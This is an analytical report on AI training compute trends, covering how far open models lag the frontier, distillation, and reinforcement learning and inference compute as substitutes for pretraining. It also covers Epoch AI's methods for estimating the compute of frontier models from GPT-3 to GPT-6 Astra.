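| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 points 93 days earlier. Other measures give slightly longer delays. Epoch AI finds that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a delay of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

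A short delay alone doesn't imply a small training run, since open models can be as large as Kimi K3. But Epoch AI estimates training compute for some of the models in its index, and these estimates suggest that a later model can match an earlier one with far less compute.

| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 147.4 |
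| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and has nearly the same score, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 86 times as much compute as K2.5. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, so neither ratio is precise. K2.5 also scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 with a little over a quarter of the compute, and the estimates for that comparison are firmer.

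### Help from larger models

A small model's training compute may leave out some of the compute used to produce it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Microsoft trained its phi models, a well-known example, largely on textbook-style passages and exercises written by larger models.

Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters uses about 200 billion operations for each token it writes or scores. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on that token takes 48 billion operations. Training the teacher takes additional compute, but the developer can spread that over every other use of the teacher.

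In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues fitted scaling laws to compare distillation with ordinary pretraining. When a teacher already existed or would serve many students, distillation did better up to a level of compute that rose with the student's size. When the developer had to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary pretraining was generally better.

Distillation probably doesn't explain most of the rise in efficiency. Xiao and colleagues found that distilled models, and models shrunk by removing parameters, usually had a lower density than the originals. Developers can also pretrain a current model without distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) used no text from language models in pretraining its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove AI-written pages from its sources. We can't tell from this how much compute such text would have saved.

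The objection is strongest when a developer is catching up. A company whose model is months behind the frontier may be able to learn from the outputs of better models, while the company with the best model has only its own to learn from. A cheaper model that relies on distillation to match a larger one is therefore weak evidence about what it costs to advance the frontier.

### Targeted benchmarks

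Developers can also train a model for the kinds of questions in well-known benchmarks, which raises its score more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models?* tested for this effect by comparing public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones.

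The delay also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity tasks, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) notes that K3 excels at coding and complex agent tasks but stands out less in ordinary chat and general writing. An average over popular benchmarks can hide such differences.

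If the private benchmarks are more accurate, open models are around four months further behind than public scores suggest, but they still reach the level of earlier frontier models within a year. Magic's multipliers are harder to explain by inflated public scores, because they are based on how well models predict private code and recent papers, not on benchmark scores.

### Facts that small models can't hold

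A model can apply reasoning methods and general skills to many problems, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates that a language model can hold about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. To check whether newer models can hold more, Li wrote a test of 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. A typical question is when a little-known university was founded.

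Among 93 open models with known sizes, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and release date made almost no difference. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it may have been zero.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code scored small models more leniently than the paper described. Correcting these problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, which they took as a sign that the method was unreliable for closed models. But the finding that factual recall hadn't improved at a given model size held up in all their checks. They also pointed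 out that this finding doesn't refute the densing law for skills such as reasoning and coding, which the law was meant to describe.

The scores of finished models fit this pattern. The base version of Llama 3 8B was 3 points behind Llama 2 70B on MMLU but 9 points behind on TriviaQA. DeepSeek reports that V4 Flash performs about as well as the much larger V4 Pro on reasoning when given more thinking time, but slightly worse on pure knowledge and the most complex agent tasks.

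A model that needs more parameters doesn't necessarily need much more compute. Li found that the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model predicts its factual knowledge better than the number of active ones does. A developer can therefore add experts to store more facts without raising the compute per token much. The model still has to be trained on each fact, often many times. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. For some uses, a model can also look facts up instead of storing them.

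### What a match implies for the next model

The methods that let a small model catch up usually improve large models too. Meta trained Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on similar amounts of text, and the larger model, which used almost nine times the compute, scored 12 points higher on average across the 11 base-model tests. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a new round of fine-tuning raised the scores of DeepSeek's V4 Flash above those of the larger V4 Pro on independent tests. V4 Flash used about a quarter of V4 Pro's pretraining compute, but V4 Pro had not received the same update.

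Suppose last year's best model took C operations to train, and a new recipe has a compute multiplier of m, meaning it can match that model with C/m operations. If the multiplier also holds for larger runs, the gain that 10C operations would have brought under the old recipe takes 10C/m under the new one.

| Multiplier | Compute to match last year's model | Compute for a gain worth ten times the old compute |
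|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33C | 3.3C |
| 10 | 0.10C | C |
| 50 | 0.02C | 0.2C |

Magic's larger run comes close to the last row. It used a sixth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute, but its multiplier on private code was 48, so DeepSeek's recipe would need about eight times V4 Pro's compute to match it there. A base model can therefore use a smaller training run and still beat the earlier leader among open base models by a wide margin.

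Whether the developers of the best closed models can do the same depends on how efficient their training recipes already are. Magic couldn't test those models because their base versions aren't available. If the developers already use most of the same improvements, their remaining gain is much less than fiftyfold, and their next step will need more compute or new methods.

Matching last year's model is also not enough for a company that wants to lead. Its rivals are improving their training recipes too, and when two companies have equally good recipes, the one with the larger training run will usually have the better model. The compute a company needs in order to lead depends on what its rivals are training now, and last year's compute is a poor guide to that.

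## Studies of reinforcement learning and inference as substitutes for pretraining

A developer can also make a model more capable without changing its pretraining, either by training it further with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade or by letting the finished model use more inference compute on each question. Since late 2024, both methods have replaced large amounts of pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning used very little compute at first, but developers have since increased that amount much faster than they have increased pretraining compute.

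### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

OpenAI's o1 popularised reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. About four months later, DeepSeek published a recipe for training one, as Raschka recounts in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026). Training starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known solutions.

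In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a typical version of the method. Their model generated 16 solutions to each maths problem, and a program graded them. If a right solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right, the average grade is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each grade leaves 0.75 for the right solutions and −0.25 for the wrong ones. The training software makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong solutions less probable, in proportion to these numbers. In the basic set-up, it processed 48 problems at a time, and the adjusted model then generated solutions to the next batch.

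The model has to solve a problem occasionally to learn from it, but nobody has to show it how. If all 16 solutions are wrong, or all 16 are right, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning provides little information per computing operation. A solution in these experiments could run to 14,000 tokens and received a single grade, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. Adding more reinforcement learning was still an efficient use of compute in late 2024 because developers had used so little of it. When post-training took 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, tripling post-training compute raised the total by only 2 per cent, and Epoch AI thinks this helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining,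 according to Khatri and colleagues.

Benchmark scores rose faster once reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first versions of o1, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar change in three of four measures, where reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast.

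The three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. It also notes that developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

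### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Pretraining is roughly constant in figures that Anthropic published in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds.

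The table gives figures that the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
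| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. Anthropic also tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public settings.

The three Claude models have the same loss, but their scores span more than 10 points. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. OpenAI released these two models less than a year apart, whereas a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning training.

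GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, and unlike o3, it wasn't a reasoning model. It scores 10 points more than GPT-4o, which wasn't one either, so better pretraining still helped, though less than reasoning training did.

This natural experiment has several limitations. The reasoning models use far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o, so the 22-point gap reflects both better training and more inference compute. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, and two models that predict code equally well may differ on other text. The figures also omit the most useful comparison, GPT-4.5 with as much reinforcement learning as o3.

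### The tenfold estimate

Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Its example uses round figures for GPT-4.5, about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the newer methods, the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance after $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total cost from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine.

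Epoch AI calls the estimate rough and says it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. A developer that cares mostly about maths could cut compute more than tenfold, while one that cares about obscure facts might save almost nothing. The saving applies only to the final run, since experiments with new kinds of post-training also take compute.

Even if the estimate is right, a developer can't repeat the saving indefinitely. It was possible because post-training was a tiny part of the total, and the next table shows how quickly the calculation changes as post-training's share grows.

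| Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Total after tripling post-training | Total after ten times the post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02× | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.18× | 1.8× |
| 100% | 2× | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 2.8× | 9.2× |

Once post-training takes as much compute as pretraining, tripling it doubles total training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. Epoch AI therefore wrote in September 2025 that the growth probably couldn't last much more than another year. It also expected total training compute to start rising again, after OpenAI had been able to make GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training took so little.

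Total training compute hasn't necessarily risen far since. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP each, including reinforcement learning.

### S-shaped returns

How much a developer gains from each further step depends on the shape of the returns. Khatri and colleagues measured it in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia GB200 chips. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems, going through the set many times, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The share of correct solutions followed an S-shaped curve:

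R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are correct after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share before training starts. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute increases without limit. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

For the team's final recipe, B was about 2. The formula then gives these gains:

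| Compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| M/3 | 10% |
| M | 50% |
| 3M | 90% |
| 10M | 99% |

The first tenfold increase beyond M raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 50 to 99 per cent, so another tenfold increase can add only the remaining 1 per cent. Pretraining loss falls more gradually, with each tenfold increase removing about a third of its reducible part.

The curve predicts accurately within the range of the experiments. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. Even if every chip had run at its full rated speed of about 2.5e15 operations a second, that run would have used only 9e23 FLOP, so these results come from runs well below frontier scale.

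The formula describes one model, one training recipe and one set of problems, and changing any of them can move the ceiling. In one comparison, the team raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by having the model's last layer calculate with higher precision, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Other changes, such as to how the software averages results across problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

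A developer that reaches a ceiling can therefore try a better recipe or harder problems, but it has to find or write those problems first. Epoch AI lists a shortage of good training environments among the possible limits on further growth.

### Ord's argument and the replies

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning makes poor use of additional compute. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. They show o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to answer each question. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

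Ord then compares the slopes and finds that the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so an improvement that takes a hundred times the inference compute takes about ten thousand times the reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make increases of that size while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget, but they can't repeat them once it is a large part. Ord also thinks that growth in pretraining has stalled, and concludes that future progress will depend less on training compute than forecasters had assumed and more on inference, which users pay for each time they use a model.

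A common reply is that developers moved to reinforcement learning because it improved models more cheaply, and would have done so even if pretraining was working as well as ever. On this view, the fact that OpenAI put little effort into GPT-4.5 after its release is weak evidence about the returns to pretraining. Ord accepts that loss is probably still falling as scaling laws predict, but doubts that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute now brings practical gains as large as earlier tenfold increases did.

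The charts are also weak evidence about later models. They show one early recipe on one competition, and Khatri and colleagues found that recipes differ in both ceiling and efficiency. Epoch AI found that the index rose steadily, when it should have slowed if returns had collapsed after o1. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and that each then rose at a roughly constant rate. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both changes, arriving later at Anthropic. But better pretraining and more inference compute also contributed to these trends, so the trends can't establish the returns to reinforcement learning alone.

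The step from o1 to o3 is a more direct test. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between the two models, and Anthropic's figures show a gain of 6.5 points at almost the same loss. By the arithmetic above, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by 9 per cent when post-training is 1 per cent of pretraining, and by 450 per cent when the two are equal. The same 6.5 points would be well worth the extra compute in the first case and questionable in the second. Ord's conclusion seems right for a developer that keeps its recipe and already uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, but it doesn't rule out better recipes.

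### Using more compute for each question

A model can use more inference compute by writing longer reasoning, making several attempts or revising its answer. Users can now often choose how much compute it uses. Raschka notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, each with five or six settings for reasoning effort.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, an influential early study, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with training a larger model. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 competition maths problems. They trained one version of the model to revise its own answers, and a separate model to score each step of a solution so that a search program could pursue the most promising steps. Easy questions benefited most from repeated revision, while harder ones often needed a mixture of revisions and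 fresh attempts. When the researchers chose the method by difficulty, they needed as little as a quarter of the compute to match the results of simply picking the best of many attempts.

Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times the parameters and gave a single answer. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same text, takes M times as much compute to train and to run. If the small model uses this compute for inference instead, its budget for each question rises by a factor of

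M + 3(M − 1)/r

where r is the number of tokens the model generates in its lifetime for each token of pretraining. The 3 appears because training takes about 6N operations per token and generation about 2N. The table applies the formula to the three values of r in the study, with M equal to 14.

| Tokens generated per pretraining token | Increase in the small model's inference budget |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× |
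| 0.79 | 63× |
| 22 | 16× |

The less people use the model, the more of the compute saved in training is available for extra work on each question. Snell and colleagues found that extra inference usually worked better than a larger model on easy and medium questions, or when the model generated few tokens overall. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model did better.

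The study favoured the small model by enlarging the other model without training it on more text, which is an inefficient way to use 14 times the compute, and by leaving out the compute needed to judge how hard each question was. But the small model predated large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which has since made extra inference far more productive.

Unlike training, inference has to be paid for with every task. But Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against treating every rise in inference cost as a substitution for pretraining. A model that completes a week's work will use more compute than one that completes an hour's work, but it may cost no more relative to what a person would charge. Substitution here means using more compute for the same task.

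### Improvement beyond the training range

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning, but at first only up to the lengths it practised in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, gives the example of a model whose reasoning never exceeds 100,000 tokens in training. If the model gains nothing from a million tokens in use, its developer has to train it on longer reasoning before longer reasoning will improve its results. Tillman thinks o1 and R1 had this limitation.

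Other models keep improving well past the amounts of compute they used per task in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. The definition starts with a level N, chosen so that tasks using more than N operations each account for at most 1 per cent of all training compute. This prevents a few unusually long tasks from changing the result. Two measures then describe how the model performs beyond N:

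- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. A model that improves up to 20N has a ceiling of 20.
- The slope compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier trend would predict. If a model gained 4 points for every tenfold increase below N and gains 2 points for every tenfold increase above it, the slope is 0.5.

Training compute can be saved if a model benefits from far more compute per task after deployment than it used per task in training. Tillman describes a model that uses 1e17 FLOP on each training task and still benefits from 1e21 FLOP on a task after deployment. Training it directly on tasks of that size would take 10,000 times as much compute for each attempt.

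Tillman believes that AI companies began to master this kind of extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. It is probably easiest in maths and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. But people outside the companies don't know how much compute the models used per task in training, so they can't calculate N for most leading models or tell how much training compute the extrapolation has already saved.

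### Whether better pretraining helps both substitutes

Most of the evidence suggests that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on the pretrained model. A pretrained model can learn from a problem that it solves once in 16 attempts, but not from one that it always fails. Khatri and colleagues also applied their reinforcement learning recipe to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters. Scout needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to beat the final result of the 8-billion-parameter model, and its performance ceiling was much higher. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, treats model size as the most important factor that the team varied. The two models also differed in design and pretraining data, so size may not account for the whole difference.

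The benefit of inference compute also depends on the model. On the hardest questions in Snell's study, more attempts helped little because each attempt had almost no chance of success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, sees reason to believe that new models improve most at high levels of spending per task. They can reach some scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price.

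*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) reports tests of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of adjustable size. Larger models solved bigger problems, with diminishing returns, but the number of tokens they needed for a correct answer didn't fall consistently as the models grew. Since each token takes more operations in a larger model, a problem that a smaller model can also solve takes more computation with the larger one.

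Lower loss also doesn't translate into higher scores at a fixed rate. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but 机器之心 reports that the rise in capability scores hasn't sped up by nearly as much. A clean test would give the same reinforcement learning and inference budget to models that differ only in their pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues name scaling laws that cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning as a next step for research.

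## Outside estimates of the compute used by successive frontier models

OpenAI published the number of parameters and training tokens for GPT-3, so anyone can calculate how much compute its training took. The company did not publish these numbers for GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. Most of what outsiders know about the training compute of recent frontier models comes from Epoch AI's estimates.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

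Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes three methods for models without a published figure. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the numbers of parameters and tokens, usually with the formula C ≈ 6ND. If it doesn't know those numbers, it uses the hardware:

compute = chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, training the image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of running 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. A V100 can perform 1.25e14 operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30 per cent utilisation, the total is 8.1e21 FLOP.

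When Epoch AI has too little information for either method, it infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0e24 FLOP to train, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP.

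The benchmark method works only if the new model's training recipe is about as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curve. A better recipe raises scores without extra compute, so the method overestimates the compute of newer models. Epoch AI therefore didn't apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on inference compute. Studies of how compute affects benchmark scores should exclude all estimates made this way, because using compute figures inferred from benchmark scores would be circular.

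### Errors and missing figures

Epoch AI gives each record one of three labels. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart built on the database, explains them.

| Label | 90 per cent interval | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | A technical paper gives the number of chips and the training time |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | A detailed leak, or the size of a known data centre |
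| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | The compute of other models with similar capabilities |

These errors are large compared with a tenfold step. If two Confident estimates differ by a factor of ten and their errors are independent, the 90 per cent interval for the true factor runs from about 2 to 47. If both estimates are Speculative instead, the model with the lower estimate has roughly a one-in-five chance of having used more compute.

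Our World in Data reports that Epoch AI's database contains 1,102 notable models, such as those that set a new state of the art or had many users. About half have no compute estimate. Many of those are the newest leading models, so the largest training run with an estimate may not be the largest overall.

### Growth of four to five times a year

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 4 to 6 times), or about 10,000-fold in total. For notable models of all kinds, Our World in Data puts growth at about 4.3 times a year since 2010. A tenfold increase takes 17 months at five times a year and 19 months at 4.3 times.

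In this database, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out, whatever its capability. The fivefold trend therefore describes the largest runs, which didn't always produce the best models. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At five times a year, compute would have grown 56-fold in that time.

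Developers repeatedly produced the best model of the day with compute increases much smaller than tenfold. This is strong evidence against the claim that a company needs ten times the compute to take the lead.

### The record from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-4 estimate relies on leaked details. In 2025 the newsletter writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, estimated GPT-4's training compute in three ways. The reported 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give 2.2e25 FLOP. The reported hardware, 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for three months at 33 per cent utilisation, gives 2.0e25. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 100 gives 3e25, but this assumes the hundredfold increase between generations that a forecaster would want to test. Epoch AI's figure, from chips and training time, is 2.1e25.

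Epoch AI has published conflicting evidence on GPT-4.5's training compute. In a 2025 list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, it inferred from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4e25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4's compute. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, it estimated that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations a second, so at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation the run used between 0.9e26 and 7e26 FLOP. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.6e26 FLOP, or 12 times GPT-4's compute.

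The hardware estimate is more believable. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training across several clusters of chips. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5, which it estimates used 6.6e25 FLOP. The benchmark estimate implies that the two models used about the same amount.

The table uses the hardware midpoint for GPT-4.5 and Epoch AI's estimates for the later models.

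| Model | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Factor from previous row | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | – | Small, since OpenAI published its size and data |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 68× | Speculative, from leaked details |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.6e26 | 12× | 0.9e26 to 7e26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 1.9× | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 0.13× | Speculative |
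| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4e26 | 14× | An outside estimate, not an OpenAI figure |

The change in estimated compute from one model to the next ranges from a 68-fold rise to a fall of almost 90 per cent. Only two of the changes are close to a tenfold rise, and one of those depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-6 Astra took about 14 times as much compute as GPT-5, but about 3.6 times as much as GPT-4.5.

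xAI's Grok 4 shows how rough these figures are. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and on vague statements from xAI. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, that many hours would give 2.7e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. Reaching 5e26 would take 56 per cent utilisation, or some calculations at lower precision, which chips perform faster. The Speculative label formally allows anything from 1.6e25 to 1.6e28 FLOP, but the top of that range is impossible. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about 12 years to perform that many operations.

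The estimate for GPT-6 Astra fits what is known about its hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the model's training the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, each capable of about 2.5e15 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them would take 109 days to reach 9.4e26 FLOP. A longer run or more chips would raise the total.

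### The slowdown after Grok 3

The compute used in the largest known training run grew on trend until early 2025. Grok 3, released that February, was the first model in the database above 1e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from the database, estimates its training compute at 4.6e26 FLOP, based on training time on 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statement that Grok 3 took about 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. That is 22 times GPT-4's compute, 23 months after GPT-4's release, which matches growth of five times a year.

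Since then, the maximum has risen much more slowly.

| Starting model | Months until GPT-6 Astra | Estimated rise in compute | Rise at five times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42 | 45× | 280× |
| Grok 3 | 19 | 2.0× | 13× |
| Grok 4 | 14 | 1.9× | 6.5× |

If the compute used in the largest training run had grown from Grok 4's level at the trend rate, it would have reached about 3.3e27 FLOP in September 2026, three and a half times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Even growth of four times a year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, would have given 2.5e27 FLOP.

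An error in Grok 4's estimate could explain this gap, because GPT-6 Astra would be on trend if Grok 4 had really taken 1.4e26 FLOP. The comparison with Grok 3 is more reliable, because Epoch AI labels that estimate Confident. Even if Grok 3 took only a third of the estimated compute, the rise to GPT-6 Astra would be sixfold, still below the thirteenfold rise that the trend implies. To be on trend from Grok 3, GPT-6 Astra would have needed about 5.9e27 FLOP, or 22 months of training on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. One of the models with no estimate may still have used more compute.

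Most of the rise in training compute since Grok 3 could have come from faster chips. xAI had already used 100,000 H100s for Grok 3, and each of OpenAI's newer chips is about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

The supply of chips helps explain the slowdown. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. Because the company also needed chips for experiments and for running its products, he called tying up about half of them for three months "pretty irresponsible". He didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027. GPT-6 Astra's estimated total training compute is just under 1e27 FLOP.

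### Zuckerberg's forecast for Llama 4

On an earnings call in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that training Llama 4 would probably take almost ten times as much compute as Llama 3. Meta had just released Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, so his forecast implied nearly 4e26 FLOP for Llama 4.

Meta announced the Llama 4 models in April 2025, while the largest, Behemoth, was still in training. Epoch AI made a preliminary estimate of Behemoth's training compute, 5.2e25 FLOP, from its parameters and training data. That is 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and about a seventh of what Zuckerberg had forecast. Meta postponed Behemoth's release, and the company's next major model was Muse Spark.

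The Llama 4 models that Meta did release were much smaller. Llama 4 Scout has 17 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 370 trillion tokens to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion.

Zuckerberg's statement described a spending plan and poorly predicted the compute Meta used. Llama 4's weak reception doesn't establish that Meta needed the compute it had planned but didn't use. Epoch AI notes that Behemoth didn't clearly beat competitors' best models on benchmarks, although it used more compute than most of them. Meta later reported a more than tenfold efficiency gain over Llama 4 Maverick, which suggests that Llama 4's training recipe was a large part of the problem.

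### Whether GPT-4.5 fell short

GPT-4.5 is the best-known test of a tenfold step, and people still disagree about the result. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic of current AI methods who called the model "a nothing burger". Two former OpenAI employees told Fortune that the company originally meant it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the broad jump in ability expected of a GPT-5. You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. tmychow notes that OpenAI's launch video also showed it doing worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that was 50 times cheaper.

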